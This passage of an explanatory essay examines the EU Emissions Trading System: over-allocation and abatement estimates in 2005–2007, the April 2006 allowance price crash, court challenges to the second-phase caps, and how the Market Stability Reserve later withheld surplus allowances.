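Whether Europe as a whole over-allocated in 2005 therefore depends on where in the estimated range the actual abatement fell. If plants cut 70 million tonnes, the allowances they received slightly exceeded what they would have emitted without the carbon market, but if they cut 144 million, the allowances were about 3 percent below that level. Counting the reserved allowances makes over-allocation much more likely, though some of those would have gone to new plants with emissions of their own.

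Plants had a reason to cut emissions even under such a generous cap, because allowances had a substantial price throughout 2005. Power companies could respond quickly by burning less coal and more gas. Clò explains how to calculate the allowance price at which this switch pays. As an invented example, suppose the coal for a megawatt-hour of electricity costs €20 and causes 0.9 tonnes of emissions, while the gas costs €32 and causes 0.4 tonnes. Gas then costs €12 more and saves half a tonne, so it is cheaper once an allowance costs more than €24. If gas becomes more expensive, as it did in 2005, the switch requires a higher allowance price.

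Ellerman and Buchner suspect that many of the cuts came from small changes in how managers ran existing plants. Analysts tend to overlook these changes because they think of abatement as installing new machinery.

### Estimates for the whole trial period

In a later article that added the data for 2006, Ellerman and Buchner put emissions over the first two years at about 3 percent below the allowances allocated. Anderson and Di Maria (2011), in *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS*, used a dynamic panel model instead of growth rates to estimate what emissions would have been without the market in 2005–2007. The model was fitted to historical industrial emissions from the member states and used each country's earlier emissions to help predict its later ones. They compared its predictions with the allowances issued and the emissions recorded.

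They found abatement in some places and, in others, emissions above the counterfactual, which they call emissions inflation. An earlier version, Di Maria, Anderson and Convery's *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* (2009), reported very different amounts.

| Total for 2005–2007 | 2009 working paper | 2011 article |
|---|---|---|
| Over-allocation (million allowances) | 376 | 280 |
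| Abatement (million tonnes) | 107 | 247 |
| Emissions inflation (million tonnes) | 119 | 73 |
| Net effect on emissions (million tonnes) | +12 | −174 (calculated) |

According to the working paper, the scheme had slightly increased emissions. Two years later, the published figures implied a cut of 174 million tonnes, or about 58 million a year. Most likely, the published model produced a higher counterfactual, the estimate of what emissions would have been without the scheme. A higher counterfactual would lower the estimates of over-allocation and inflation and raise the estimate of abatement, and all three moved in those directions. If recorded emissions were the same in both versions, the counterfactual needed to rise by only 186 million tonnes, about 3 percent of three years' emissions, to change the scheme's estimated effect from a slight increase in emissions to a modest cut.

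The published results are close to Ellerman and Buchner's more cautious estimates. Over-allocation of 280 million allowances averages about 93 million a year, compared with their estimate of up to 100 million for 2005. The net cut of 58 million tonnes a year is near the bottom of their range. This agreement gives the estimates only limited support, because both methods extrapolate from emissions before the scheme.

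Emissions inflation can be rational. Anderson and Di Maria suggest that uncertainty about future policy may have caused it. A firm may hesitate to cut emissions now if it suspects that the government will base its next free allocation on recent emissions. Suppose a plant can save a €15 allowance by avoiding a tonne this year, but expects the lower record to cost it one €20 allowance in the next phase. Even if avoiding the tonne costs nothing, the plant is better off emitting it. The working paper also attributed the inflation to over-allocation itself.

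### Plants inside and outside the scheme

More recent studies avoid the unreliable baselines by comparing plants that the scheme covered with similar plants that it did not. They can do this because coverage depended on size. The scheme covered a combustion plant rated at 21 megawatts but not one rated at 19, even if the two were otherwise similar. If emissions fell by 8 percent at covered plants and by 5 percent at similar uncovered plants, researchers would attribute the extra 3 percentage points to the scheme.

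Bogachev and Venmans (2026) review this work in *The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions* and report that such studies typically find very modest emissions cuts in the first phase. In the studies they cite, Jaraite and Di Maria found no reduction in Lithuania between 2005 and 2010, and Calel found none in Britain between 2005 and 2012. Calel did find that covered British companies spent 20 to 30 percent more on research and development and obtained 100 to 150 additional low-carbon patents.

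Ellerman and Buchner's method implies that Lithuania would have emitted 8.9 million tonnes in 2005 without the carbon market, so 2.3 million of its 6.9 million spare allowances would have come from abatement. If Jaraite and Di Maria's Lithuanian result is right, almost all of the surplus was over-allocation. Their finding also supports the suspicion that eastern baselines were too high, but it doesn't prove that no plant cut its emissions. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, describes the result as no significant effect, and a small effect would be hard to detect in a country with about 100 covered plants.

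Comparisons of this kind also tend to leave out large coal-fired power stations, because these have no uncovered counterparts of similar size. Bogachev and Venmans say that their sample consists mostly of smaller companies near the inclusion threshold. But large power stations produced a big share of covered emissions and could switch fuel. The matched studies could therefore be right about small plants while Ellerman and Buchner are right that total emissions fell.

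Two other methods use different comparison groups to estimate what emissions would have been without the carbon market. Bayer and Aklin combined sectors outside the scheme so that their emissions before 2005 tracked those of the covered sectors. Biancalani and colleagues used industrial emissions in seven countries outside Europe. As Bogachev and Venmans point out, a decline in industry can look like an effect of the carbon price under the first method. A crisis that hits only Europe, or climate policies elsewhere, can distort the results of the second. Every method depends on the assumption that the covered plants and the comparison group would have developed alike without the market, and no later data can confirm this.

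The evidence is strong enough to say that Lithuania and several other countries issued more allowances than their plants would have used. Some abatement is also likely, probably tens of millions of tonnes a year. It is still uncertain whether the 2005 cap for Europe as a whole was above what emissions would have been without the scheme, because the errors in the estimates are about as large as the surplus.

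### Other programs that began with too many permits

An earlier emissions market, California's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM), also started with a surplus. It opened in 1994 and covered nitrogen oxides and sulfur oxides, which cause local air pollution. In its first two years, initial allocations were roughly 40 to 60 percent above actual emissions. Officials had to leave room for economic recovery because the program began during a recession, but the US Environmental Protection Agency later concluded that they had left far too much. Its evaluators found no economic analysis to justify the margin, and the region's output had grown by only about 13 percent since the program began.

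This comparison with output gives a rough counterfactual. Even if emissions had grown as fast as the economy, plants would not have needed a margin of 40 percent. Uncertainty about abatement makes the European case hard to judge, but it matters much less here because the surplus was so large.

RECLAIM also reduced the number of permits every year, so the cap eventually became binding. In 2005, permits to emit a ton of nitrogen oxides in 2010 or later sold for around $10,000. But because of the early surplus, emissions fell more slowly for many years than they had under the regulations the program replaced.

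California's carbon market later developed a surplus too. Energy Innovation, an American energy policy group, estimated that the excess in the linked market of California, Quebec and Ontario would reach 270 million tonnes by 2020 if governments did nothing. Firms there can bank allowances, so the concern was that they would use the surplus to emit more in later years than the governments intended. Energy Innovation recommended lowering future caps to make up for it. Carlson (2018), in *Addressing Cap-and-Trade Program's Overallocation of Allowances*, told California legislators that any solution might involve trade-offs among the program's goals.

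## Why the allowance price halved in four days and ended near zero

From January 2005 to April 2006, traders in the European carbon market knew roughly how many allowances governments would issue but not how much the covered plants were emitting, because nobody had yet added up a year of verified emissions. When the first figures came out, the allowance price fell by more than half within a week. About a year later, allowances were almost worthless.

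### The price from 2005 to 2007

An allowance cost about €10 when the market opened. According to Grubb and Neuhoff, the price rose to nearly €30 during 2005 and then moved between €20 and €30 until the following spring. Some observers expected it to go higher. On Friday 21 April 2006, the trade newsletter *Carbon Market Europe* ran a guest editorial headlined "CO2 price still too low".

Ellerman and Buchner report that the spot price (the price for immediate delivery) closed at €29.20 on Monday 24 April. On Tuesday the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7 and 15 percent less than their allocations, and the price fell by about 10 percent. France and Belgium's Walloon region then reported surpluses too, and Spain reported a smaller shortage than traders had expected. On Friday 28 April the price closed at €13.35, 54 percent below Monday's level.

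The Washington Times (2006) added Estonia to the list of countries with a surplus and noted that governments had never before reported the plants' actual emissions. Most of the 25 member states had still not done so. But if the Dutch, Czech and French totals had been too generous, others probably had been too, and traders sold without waiting for the remaining reports.

The price fell to €11.50 on 2 May and then partly recovered, according to IEMA (2006), a British professional body for environmental managers. News followed that Germany, the country with the largest allocation, had a surplus. Official figures reprinted by Mondo Visione put German plants' 2005 emissions at 473.7 million tonnes, against an average yearly allocation of 495.1 million. The Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2006) reported that the price dropped to €9.25 around 12 May, its lowest in a year.

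On 15 May the European Commission published the figures for 21 countries, with Poland's still missing. Plants in those 21 countries had emitted 1,785.3 million tonnes, about 2.4 percent less than their average yearly allocation. With most of the data out, the price stayed near €15 until late September. It then slid for months, and in 2007 it fell below 20 cents, according to Ifri, the French Institute of International Relations.

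*Pricing emission permits in the absence of abatement* (Hintermann, 2012) gives yearly totals. The trading volumes in the table include some second-phase allowances.

| | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price (€) | 18.40 | 18.05 | 0.72 |
| Allowances traded (millions) | 262 | 817 | 1,364 |
| Allowances allocated (millions) | 2,099 | 2,072 | 2,079 |
| Emissions (million tonnes) | 2,010 | 2,031 | 2,041 |
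| Surplus (millions) | 89 | 41 | 39 |

Traders could already buy contracts for allowances valid from 2008. These also lost value in late April 2006, since the news affected every delivery date, but they did not fall to near zero as the first-phase allowances did, because a plant could not use a 2007 allowance for 2008 emissions. If, to use round figures, a 2008 allowance cost €20 and a 2007 allowance cost ten cents, a plant would have paid 200 times as much to emit a tonne on 1 January 2008 as on the day before.

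### How the chance of a shortage sets the price

In the usual theory, the price of an allowance equals the cost of avoiding one more tonne, as in the example of the power company and the cement maker. Hintermann instead analyzes the extreme case in which firms cannot reduce their emissions at all. This assumption is partly justified, because trading began little more than a year after the directive, and new equipment often takes more than three years to plan and install. Power companies could in principle switch from coal to gas, but many had long-term contracts that required them to take a certain amount of fuel.

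If nobody can cut emissions, an allowance has only two possible values at the end of 2007. When total emissions exceed the cap, some firms are short of allowances. For each missing one, they pay the €40 penalty and still have to hand over a 2008 allowance. A spare allowance saves its holder both costs. When total emissions are below the cap, every firm can get what it needs and a spare allowance is worth nothing. Before the end, nobody knows which it will be, so the price is roughly

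price = probability of a market-wide shortage × (€40 + price of a 2008 allowance).

The shortage has to be market-wide because a single plant short of allowances can buy them from others. It also has to last until the end of the phase because a plant that was short for 2005 or 2006 could use the next year's allowances early. A cash-or-nothing option is an asset that pays a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing otherwise.

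With a 2008 allowance at €20, the cost of being short is €60. Ignoring interest, each price then corresponds to a probability.

| Time | Price | Implied chance of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2006 | €29.20 | 49% |
| 28 April 2006 | €13.35 | 22% |
| Summer 2006 | about €15 | about 25% |
| During 2007 | €0.10 | 0.2% |

This helps explain why the price stayed near €15 for months after everyone had learned of the surplus. More than a year and a half of the phase remained, and a cold winter, a dry year for hydroelectric dams or faster economic growth could still have used up the spare allowances. As long as traders gave this a one-in-four chance, €15 was a reasonable price.

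The formula also explains the later slide. Let S be the number of allowances left for the rest of the phase, μ the emissions traders expect in that time, and s the standard deviation of their forecast, a measure of how uncertain it is. Hintermann assumes that the forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The probability of a shortage is then

Φ((μ − S) / s),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The next table applies this to invented figures, again with a cost of €60 for being short.

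| Expected surplus, S − μ (millions) | Uncertainty, s (millions) | Chance of a shortage | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | €30.00 |
| 80 | 100 | 21% | €12.70 |
| 80 | 50 | 5.5% | €3.30 |
| 80 | 25 | 0.07% | €0.04 |

Between the first and second rows, traders learn to expect a surplus of 80 million allowances, and the price falls by more than half. After that, the expected surplus doesn't change, and the price falls from €12.70 to four cents only because there is less time left for something to use up the surplus.

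Hintermann needed daily emissions to test the formula, but nobody had measured them, so he estimated them from electricity consumption and rainfall in 20 countries. He included rainfall because power plants burn less coal and gas when dams are full. He then fitted the formula to daily allowance prices from 2006 and 2007. The simpler of his two versions accounts for 81 percent of the price movement that remains after allowing for different average levels before and after the April crash. It implies that traders raised their estimate of the allowances available to power companies by between 81 and 116 million when the 2005 figures came out. That range is plausible, since the actual surplus that year was 89 million.

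In his second version, traders can change both their estimate and how certain they are of it. This version fits better, accounting for 95 percent of the same movement, but it implies that traders changed their estimate by only 8 to 11 million and became much more confident. Hintermann suggests that they may have become too confident. Both versions can follow the price closely because the chance of a shortage depends on the surplus divided by the uncertainty, so a trader who expects a larger surplus may offer the same price as one who is surer of a small surplus.

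### What the formula omits

Interest makes only a small difference. At the 10 percent annual rate Hintermann uses, discounting the €40 penalty from late April 2006 to the end of 2007 lowers it to about €34 and raises the implied chance of a shortage on 28 April from 22 to 25 percent. The price of 2008 allowances matters somewhat more. If one had cost €30 on 24 April, being short would have cost €70, and the implied probability of a shortage would have been 42 percent instead of 49. Part of the fall that week therefore reflects cheaper 2008 allowances, not only a lower chance of a shortage.

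The assumption that nobody can cut emissions matters most. If power companies could have made up any shortage by switching fuel at €30 a tonne, nobody would have paid more than €30 for an allowance. A price of €29.20 would then imply a 97 percent chance of a shortage, and the price on 28 April just under 45 percent. The percentages in the table of dates are therefore rough translations of the price, not measures of what traders believed. Hintermann calls his model a "polar case" and accepts that plants probably made some cuts, as Ellerman and Buchner had estimated.

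The formula also leaves out fear and poor information. A power company that fears running short may pay more for an allowance than the risk justifies, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average loss. The formula also assumes that firms with surplus allowances sell them. If they don't, the price can be high even when there is no shortage.

### Why the price was so high before April 2006

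Since the plants had a surplus in 2005, the price of almost €30 is harder to explain than its fall. Grubb and Neuhoff give two reasons for the rise. The Commission had resisted governments that wanted larger allocations, so the cap looked tighter than expected. Gas prices also jumped, which made switching away from coal more expensive. According to them, the allowance price followed the gap between coal and gas prices up to nearly €30 and then diverged from it.

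Statistical studies give this explanation only limited support. Hintermann (2010), in *Allowance price drivers in the first phase of the EU ETS*, modelled what the price would have been if it reflected the cost of cutting emissions. He concluded that this cost did not drive prices at first, and that the verified figures of April 2006 largely corrected the problem. Two years later he wrote, more cautiously, that fuel prices explained only a minor share of the price movement even after April 2006. An earlier study by Mansanet-Bataller and colleagues found that the allowance price in 2005 moved most clearly with the oil price. That is odd, because European power stations burned very little oil and the scheme did not cover transport. Gas prices probably help explain why the allowance price rose in 2005, but not why it stayed above €20 for so long.

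Some of the missing supply was in eastern Europe, where plants had a large surplus but could not sell it because registries were late. *European system for cutting CO2 emissions is working well*, a 2008 news release from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributes the unstable prices partly to these gaps. Power companies in the west were short of allowances and had reason to buy early. Many industrial firms had allowances to spare, but a small brickworks may not find it worthwhile to set up trading for a few thousand euros.

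Traders also lacked a reliable estimate of emissions to compare with the price. As late as March 2006, a leading provider of market intelligence was giving an estimate of past emissions that Grubb and Neuhoff describe as completely wrong. Similarly, Ellerman and Buchner write that when the US sulfur dioxide program held its first auction, emissions and the demand for allowances turned out to be much lower than expected.

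Hintermann (2015), in *Market power in emission permit markets*, considers the possibility that large power companies kept the allowance price up on purpose. Although most of them had to buy allowances, they could still gain from a higher allowance price because it raises the price of the electricity they sell. For example, a hypothetical company emits 100 tonnes, receives 80 free allowances and sells 200 megawatt-hours. If the allowance price rises by €10, the 20 allowances it has to buy cost €200 more. If this raises the electricity price by €5 per megawatt-hour, the company earns €1,000 more from its customers, a net gain of €800.

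All ten of the largest emitters in the power sector were in this position. Six of them held, for at least some months, more allowances than they needed for the entire phase. Hintermann checked two harmless explanations. If the firms had been speculating on a higher price, he argues, they should have agreed to sell allowances at the end of the phase, but most were buying. If they were guarding against unexpectedly high emissions, their spare allowances should have been in proportion to that risk. He had the data to check this for four firms. E.ON's and EdF's holdings were consistent with caution, but RWE and Vattenfall held more than they would have needed even in a high-emissions case that he gave a 5 percent chance.

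This makes manipulation plausible but doesn't prove it, and Hintermann acknowledges that outsiders cannot observe how the firms decided. His forecasts are probably also cruder than the firms' own. Simpler explanations can account for much of the high price. Firms feared a shortage, many holders of spare allowances did not sell, and nobody knew the total. Purchases by large power companies may have raised the price further.

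### How much bad estimates explain

The surplus in the first phase was small. Over the three years, the figures in Hintermann's table add up to 168 million unused allowances, or 2.7 percent of the total (his text also gives 189 million). In most markets, a surplus of that size would lower the price but not push it to near zero. The usual account is that governments used bad estimates, issued too many allowances and so caused the price to collapse. The American research group C2ES (2009) also attributes the weak first targets partly to missing data and haste. This helps to explain how the surplus arose, but not why such a small surplus had so large an effect on the price.

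The price ended near zero because firms could not bank their spare allowances for use from 2008 onward. If they could have, nobody would have sold an allowance for ten cents in 2007, because the holder could have waited a few months and used it in place of a 2008 allowance. The 168 million spare allowances would have added about 34 million a year to the supply for 2008–2012, less than 2 percent of annual emissions. The price of first-phase allowances would still have fallen in April 2006, when traders learned that emissions were lower than they had thought, but it would have stayed close to the price of 2008 allowances. In the foreword to Ellerman and Joskow's study, Eileen Claussen of the Pew Center on Global Climate Change likewise connects the April 2006 drop with the release of more accurate data and the later one with the lack of banking.

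The ban would have made the price unstable even if the estimates had been much better. At the end of an isolated phase, allowances are either plentiful or scarce, with little in between. If emissions over the three years had been 2.8 percent higher, the same cap would have left the market short. The price would then have risen towards the cost of the last available cut in emissions, or towards the full €60 if plants could cut no further. When a cap is set so close to expected emissions, the weather alone can push actual emissions above or below it.

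Bad emissions estimates are the most likely reason the market ended with a surplus of allowances. A cap 5 percent lower would probably have kept the price well above zero, despite the ban on saving allowances for the second phase. The lack of current data also made the fall sudden. If governments had published emissions every few months during 2005, traders would have adjusted gradually, and the price might never have reached €30. Ellerman and Joskow similarly conclude that allowance markets work better with frequent information on emissions.

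Lifting the ban on banking in 2006 would have moved the surplus into the years in which the EU had binding Kyoto targets, and plants could have emitted more in those years. Grubb and Neuhoff warned that banking the surplus without correcting its cause could repeat the problem in the more important second phase. But the Environmental Defense Fund's *Clearing the air on EU's carbon market* (2008) argues that banking has to cover a much longer period to be truly effective. Both positions are reasonable, because banking protects the price but leaves the excess allowances available for later use.

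### The first phase as a trial

Defenders of the scheme answer that the first phase was never meant to reduce emissions by much. *The European Carbon Market in Action* (Convery, Ellerman and De Perthuis, 2008) describes why the EU ran a trial. The Commission proposed a tax on carbon and energy in 1992 but withdrew it in 1997, after industry lobbied against it and some governments objected to losing control over taxation. When the Commission turned to emissions trading, American experience convinced it that a good program would take a huge amount of preparation. It therefore planned a pilot phase before the Kyoto period so that everyone could learn by doing.

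By that standard, much of the system worked. Europe had a single, widely accepted carbon price from the start, and the number of allowances traded rose each year, even as the first-phase price fell to near zero. By mid-May 2006, according to Bellona, 8,980 installations had reported their 2005 emissions as required. These installations had received 99 percent of the allowances in the 21 countries with working registries. Officials had identified 849 installations that had not met the separate requirement to hand in enough allowances, though many soon did. Ellerman and Joskow add that a significant part of European industry had begun to include the carbon price in daily production decisions. They judge that the system performed surprisingly well, given how quickly the EU had built it and how many countries were involved.

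Peter Zapfel of the European Commission made the same case during the crash. He said that people had "a bit forgotten" that the first period was for learning, and that a full yearly cycle now gave the EU "a much better fact-based platform". When the price was near zero, Petsonk, a lawyer at Environmental Defense, wrote that those who called the scheme a failure had mistaken a pilot for the real program.

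Critics worried more about the price's effect on firms' decisions than about the trial's purpose. After the first week of the crash, The Independent's *Pollution fears as credits scheme falters* warned that companies would have less incentive to cut pollution if prices stayed low. A project that avoided emissions at a cost of €20 a tonne (an invented figure) would have been worth doing on Monday 24 April, when each avoided tonne saved an allowance worth €29.20, but would have lost money by Friday. A company that had already carried out the project and kept the spare allowances until 2007 instead of selling them would have got almost nothing back. The companies that lost most in this way had cut emissions early, expecting to profit from their spare allowances.

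Price swings also discourage investment when the price is high. Grubb and Neuhoff point out that a company unsure of future carbon prices can gain by waiting until it knows more. Bellona thought the high prices of 2005 would have encouraged some of the necessary investment if companies had been able to count on them. But governments had not said how they would allocate allowances in later years, so long-term projects such as carbon capture and storage remained too risky. Marius Holm, an expert at Bellona, said after the crash that low prices were delaying these projects further. Ifri accepts much of the defense and advises readers not to "demand perfection from a prototype", but it still considers the lack of a credible price in the second half of the phase the scheme's most serious problem.

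The defense is convincing about institutions, because registries, verification and a working exchange are hard to build and Europe had all of them by 2007. It is weaker on incentives, because calling the phase a trial did not give anyone a reason to avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide in its last year. On credibility, allowances for 2008 kept a price, which is some evidence that traders had not given up on the scheme. But the price of a 2008 contract is weak evidence about whether a carbon price will support a power station that runs for 30 years.

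The verified data also had a drawback, because most governments used the 2005 figures to plan their allocations for 2008–2012. The Commission had urged them not to base future allocations on recent emissions, but Hintermann notes that governments had little other information and would have found it hard to ignore their best numbers. Firms that had avoided cutting emissions for fear of a smaller future allocation had therefore been right to worry.

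## How the EU corrected the surplus: verified data, then a reserve

Governments had to submit their plans for 2008–2012 by the end of June 2006, about six weeks after the Commission published the first verified emissions. The Commission could now compare each proposed total with what the plants had emitted. It cut the proposed totals heavily, and several governments challenged its right to do so in court. A much larger surplus still built up after 2008, for reasons that had little to do with bad data. The EU first postponed some auctions and then set up a reserve that withholds allowances under a fixed rule.

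### Recalculating the caps for 2008–2012

In November 2006 the Commission announced a single formula for every country:

highest yearly total = (verified 2005 emissions × growth factor × carbon-intensity factor) + additional emissions.

The growth factor was the country's expected economic growth from 2005 to 2010. The carbon-intensity factor was the expected change in emissions per euro of output. The same economic model produced both factors for every country. The last term covered plants that would join the scheme in 2008.

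In an invented example, a country's plants emitted 100 million tonnes in 2005. Its economy is forecast to grow by 20 percent by 2010, and its emissions per euro of output to fall by 15 percent. New plants add 2 million tonnes. The highest total is 100 × 1.20 × 0.85 + 2 = 104 million allowances. If the starting figure had been 12 percent too high, the error that Ellerman and Buchner considered for eastern Europe, the total would have been 116 million. Verified data removed the error in the starting figure, though the formula still relied on forecasts.

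Governments had asked for about 2,325 million allowances a year. The Commission allowed about 2,083 million, or 10.4 percent less. In the first phase, the cut had been about 4 percent. Eastern countries received the largest percentage cuts.

| Million tonnes or allowances a year | Emissions in 2005 | Requested for 2008–2012 | Allowed | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 12.6 | 24.4 | 12.7 | 48% |
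| Lithuania | 6.6 | 16.6 | 8.8 | 47% |
| Poland | 203.1 | 284.6 | 208.5 | 27% |
| Germany | 474.0 | 482.0 | 453.1 | 6% |
| United Kingdom | 242.4 | 246.2 | 246.2 | 0% |

Poland requested almost the same amount as the 286.2 million it had proposed in 2004, even though its plants had since turned out to emit far less. Lithuania got a third more than its 2005 emissions. It was due to close its last nuclear reactor at the end of 2009 and would have to replace the electricity.

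### Who may set the estimate

Poland and Estonia sued, and in *Poland v Commission* and *Estonia v Commission*, the EU's Court of First Instance annulled the Commission's decisions in September 2009. The court held that the directive let each government choose its own data and method and set its own total. The Commission could check a plan against the directive's criteria, even using its own model, and reject it if it broke them. But it could not replace a government's figures with its own or fix in advance the highest total it would accept.

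The Commission had argued that it could treat countries equally only by using one method for all. The court answered that equal treatment did not change the division of powers in the directive. It also found that the Commission had not properly explained what was wrong with Poland's analysis and had not examined Estonia's plan carefully enough. In March 2012 the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeals in both cases.

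The judges did not decide whose estimates were better, but the Commission's turned out to be close for both countries and the governments' far too high. Polish plants emitted roughly 200 million tonnes a year in 2008–2012, and Estonian plants about 13 million. The recession helped the Commission's estimates, since it lowered emissions after everyone had made their forecasts, but it can't explain why Estonia had asked for nearly twice what its plants emitted in 2005.

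Poland gained little from winning in court. In April 2010 the Commission accepted Poland's revised plan for 208.5 million allowances a year, the total it had wanted in 2007. By then the recession had lowered Polish emissions below that level.

A directive of April 2009 had already abolished national plans from 2013 and replaced them with one EU-wide cap. This cap would fall each year by 1.74 percent of the average quantity issued in 2008–2012, or about 38 million allowances. Setting the cap would not require forecasts of each country's emissions, so a government could no longer gain by submitting a high forecast.

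### Why a surplus returned despite good data

The new caps were tighter and their baseline was sound, but by the start of 2013 firms held 1,749,540,826 unused allowances, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). The first phase had ended with about 168 million unused allowances, less than a tenth as many.

The recession was one cause. The EU economy shrank by more than 4 percent in 2009, and emissions from the covered plants fell by 11.6 percent, from about 2.12 billion tonnes to 1.87 billion. The Commission had assumed growth in its formula. No one could have predicted a banking crisis from the verified data for 2005, and the caps stayed in force until 2012 regardless of the economy.

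Plants could also surrender international credits instead of allowances. Under the Kyoto Protocol, projects in developing countries could earn one credit for each tonne of CO2-equivalent emissions they avoided. A Chinese factory, for example, could earn credits by destroying a potent greenhouse gas. Credits were cheaper than allowances, so a plant gained by surrendering a credit and keeping its allowance. Many plants hurried to surrender credits before May 2013, when the EU stopped accepting those from certain industrial gas projects.

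According to the European Commission, plants used about 1.1 billion credits in the second phase. Without them, and with the same emissions, the surplus would have been about 650 million allowances. So credits account for more of the surplus than the recession does, although the two are hard to separate because, without credits, allowances would have cost more and plants would probably have cut their emissions further.

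The third reason was banking. This time firms could carry allowances into the next phase, so the surplus did not expire and the price stayed above zero. At the end of 2012 an allowance still cost about €6, although the surplus was around a sixth of the allowances issued in the phase.

A price of €6 was still much lower than policymakers had expected. Allowances would not become scarce for years, so traders would buy them early only at a discount. Suppose traders in 2013 expected an allowance to be worth €30 in 2028. A trader who wanted a return of 5 percent a year would have paid €14.40 for it, and one who wanted 10 percent would have paid only €7.20. Traders who doubted that the EU would stick to its cap had good reason to want the higher return.

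Koch, Fuss and colleagues (2014), in *Causes of the EU ETS price drop*, tested the usual explanations for the drop statistically. They found that economic expectations and the growth of wind and solar power affected the price, but all the causes they measured together explained only about a tenth of its changes. Most of the movement may have come from traders' changing beliefs about future policy, which are hard to measure.

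### Postponing 900 million auctions

In 2012 the Commission proposed auctioning 900 million allowances later than planned, a measure known as backloading. Governments would sell 400 million fewer in 2014, 300 million fewer in 2015 and 200 million fewer in 2016, then sell the withheld 900 million in 2019 and 2020. The total for 2013–2020 would not change.

In theory this should have had almost no effect on the price. Firms that expected 900 million extra allowances in 2019 could use their saved allowances in the meantime, and they had plenty. But when the European Parliament rejected the proposal in April 2013, the price fell by about 40 percent within hours, to less than €3. This was probably because traders took the vote as a sign that politicians would not make deeper changes either.

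Parliament approved a revised version that summer, and the postponement began in 2014. The surplus fell from about 2.1 billion allowances at the end of 2013 to about 1.8 billion at the end of 2015. Governments never auctioned the postponed allowances, because the EU ordered them into the Market Stability Reserve (MSR) when it adopted the reserve in 2015.

### How the reserve works

The MSR has operated since January 2019. Each year the Commission counts the surplus, which it calls the total number of allowances in circulation (TNAC). That total determines how many allowances governments auction over the twelve months from the following September.

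| Surplus at the end of the year | What happens to auctions |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | The reserve takes 24% of the surplus |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The reserve takes the surplus minus 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | Nothing |
| Below 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million allowances |

A separate rule releases 75 million allowances if the average price over six months is more than 2.4 times its average over the two years before.

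The middle range exists because power companies sell electricity years ahead and buy allowances at the same time, so a working market needs some unused allowances. The figure of 833 million comes from the original 2015 rule, under which the reserve took 12 percent of the surplus but never less than 100 million allowances, which is 12 percent of 833 million. A 2018 reform doubled the rate to 24 percent until 2023. In March 2023 Parliament voted by 504 to 118 to keep the higher rate, with a minimum of 200 million, until the end of 2030, according to the European Parliament's *Revision of the Market Stability Reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System* (2023).

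Because of that minimum, the reserve would take nothing from a surplus of 832 million allowances but 200 million from a surplus of 834 million. A few windy weeks could change Europe's emissions by that 2 million tonnes, and the supply would then change by a hundred times as much. Another reform in 2023 therefore changed the rule for surpluses between 833 and 1,096 million, so that the reserve takes only the amount above 833 million. At 1,096 million, this is 263 million, the same as the 24 percent the reserve takes from larger surpluses.

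The count for 2025 shows the calculation in full. It starts with the allowances that firms had banked by the beginning of 2013.

| Supply and demand from 2013 to 2025 | Allowances or tonnes |
|---|---|
| Banked from 2008–2012 | 1,749,540,826 |
| Given away free | 9,229,697,547 |
| Auctioned | 8,779,406,500 |
| Used by governments towards targets in other sectors | 36,984,541 |
| Sold to fund low-carbon projects | 300,000,000 |
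| International credits used from 2013 to 2020 | 497,248,017 |
| **Total supply** | **20,592,877,431** |
| Verified emissions | 19,568,644,185 |
| Allowances cancelled voluntarily | 739,044 |
| **Total demand** | **19,569,383,229** |
| **Surplus (TNAC)** | **1,023,494,202** |

The surplus lies between 833 and 1,096 million, so the reserve takes

1,023,494,202 − 833,000,000 = 190,494,202 allowances

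between September 2026 and August 2027, or about 15.9 million a month. At the 24 percent rate it would have taken 245.6 million. A year earlier the surplus was 1,148,049,585, which was above the upper limit, and the reserve took 24 percent of it, or 275,531,900.

Every entry in the calculation is a count from a registry or an auction report, so it needs no forecast and no estimate of what emissions would have been without the cap, which Ellerman and Buchner had to make. The reserve treats a spare allowance the same way whether it comes from a recession, a cheap foreign credit, a bad baseline or a new wind farm.

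The rule is slow, however. A tonne avoided in January 2025 enters the count published in June 2026 and can affect auctions as late as August 2027, 31 months after it was avoided. The rule also works only through auctions. In the first phase governments gave away almost all allowances, so such a reserve would have had almost nothing to withhold.

The 2018 reform added invalidation, which permanently cancels allowances in the reserve above a threshold. In 2023 the threshold was the number of allowances auctioned the previous year, and since 2024 it has been fixed at 400 million, according to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. By the end of 2024 the EU had invalidated 3.2 billion allowances, according to a Commission statement carried by the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). That is about two years of emissions from the covered sectors,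 at their average rate since 2013.

The surplus has fallen, though not every year.

| End of year | Surplus (million allowances) |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,750 |
| 2013 | about 2,100 |
| 2017 | 1,655 |
| 2019 | 1,385 |
| 2020 | 1,579 |
| 2022 | 1,135 |
| 2024 | 1,148 |
| 2025 | 1,023 |

In 2020 the pandemic cut emissions, and the surplus rose by almost 200 million allowances. The reserve then took 24 percent of the larger surplus, about 379 million, without any new decision by politicians. After the 2009 recession, the EU had negotiated for years before it withheld any allowances. The surplus hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, when emissions fell nearly as fast as the supply.

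### Did the reserve raise the price?

An allowance cost about €5 in mid-2017, €8 at the end of that year and €25 at the end of 2018. The price passed €100 for the first time in February 2023. On 17 July 2026 it was €79.11, according to S&P Global.

The timing of the price rise fits the 2018 reform, which legislators agreed in late 2017 and adopted in March 2018. The price tripled in 2018, before the reserve had withheld any allowances. Theory predicts this, because firms can bank allowances. Comparing prices in the months before and after the reserve opened therefore can't isolate its effect.

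In *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices*, Friedrich, Fries and colleagues (2019) were less convinced that traders had worked out the value of the reform. They applied statistical tests for bubbles and found a long period of explosive price growth that began in March 2018. They suggest that the reform set off speculation. The price never returned to its old level, which counts against a simple bubble. But the EU later tightened the scheme again, so the later prices don't prove that traders in 2018 had judged the first reform correctly.

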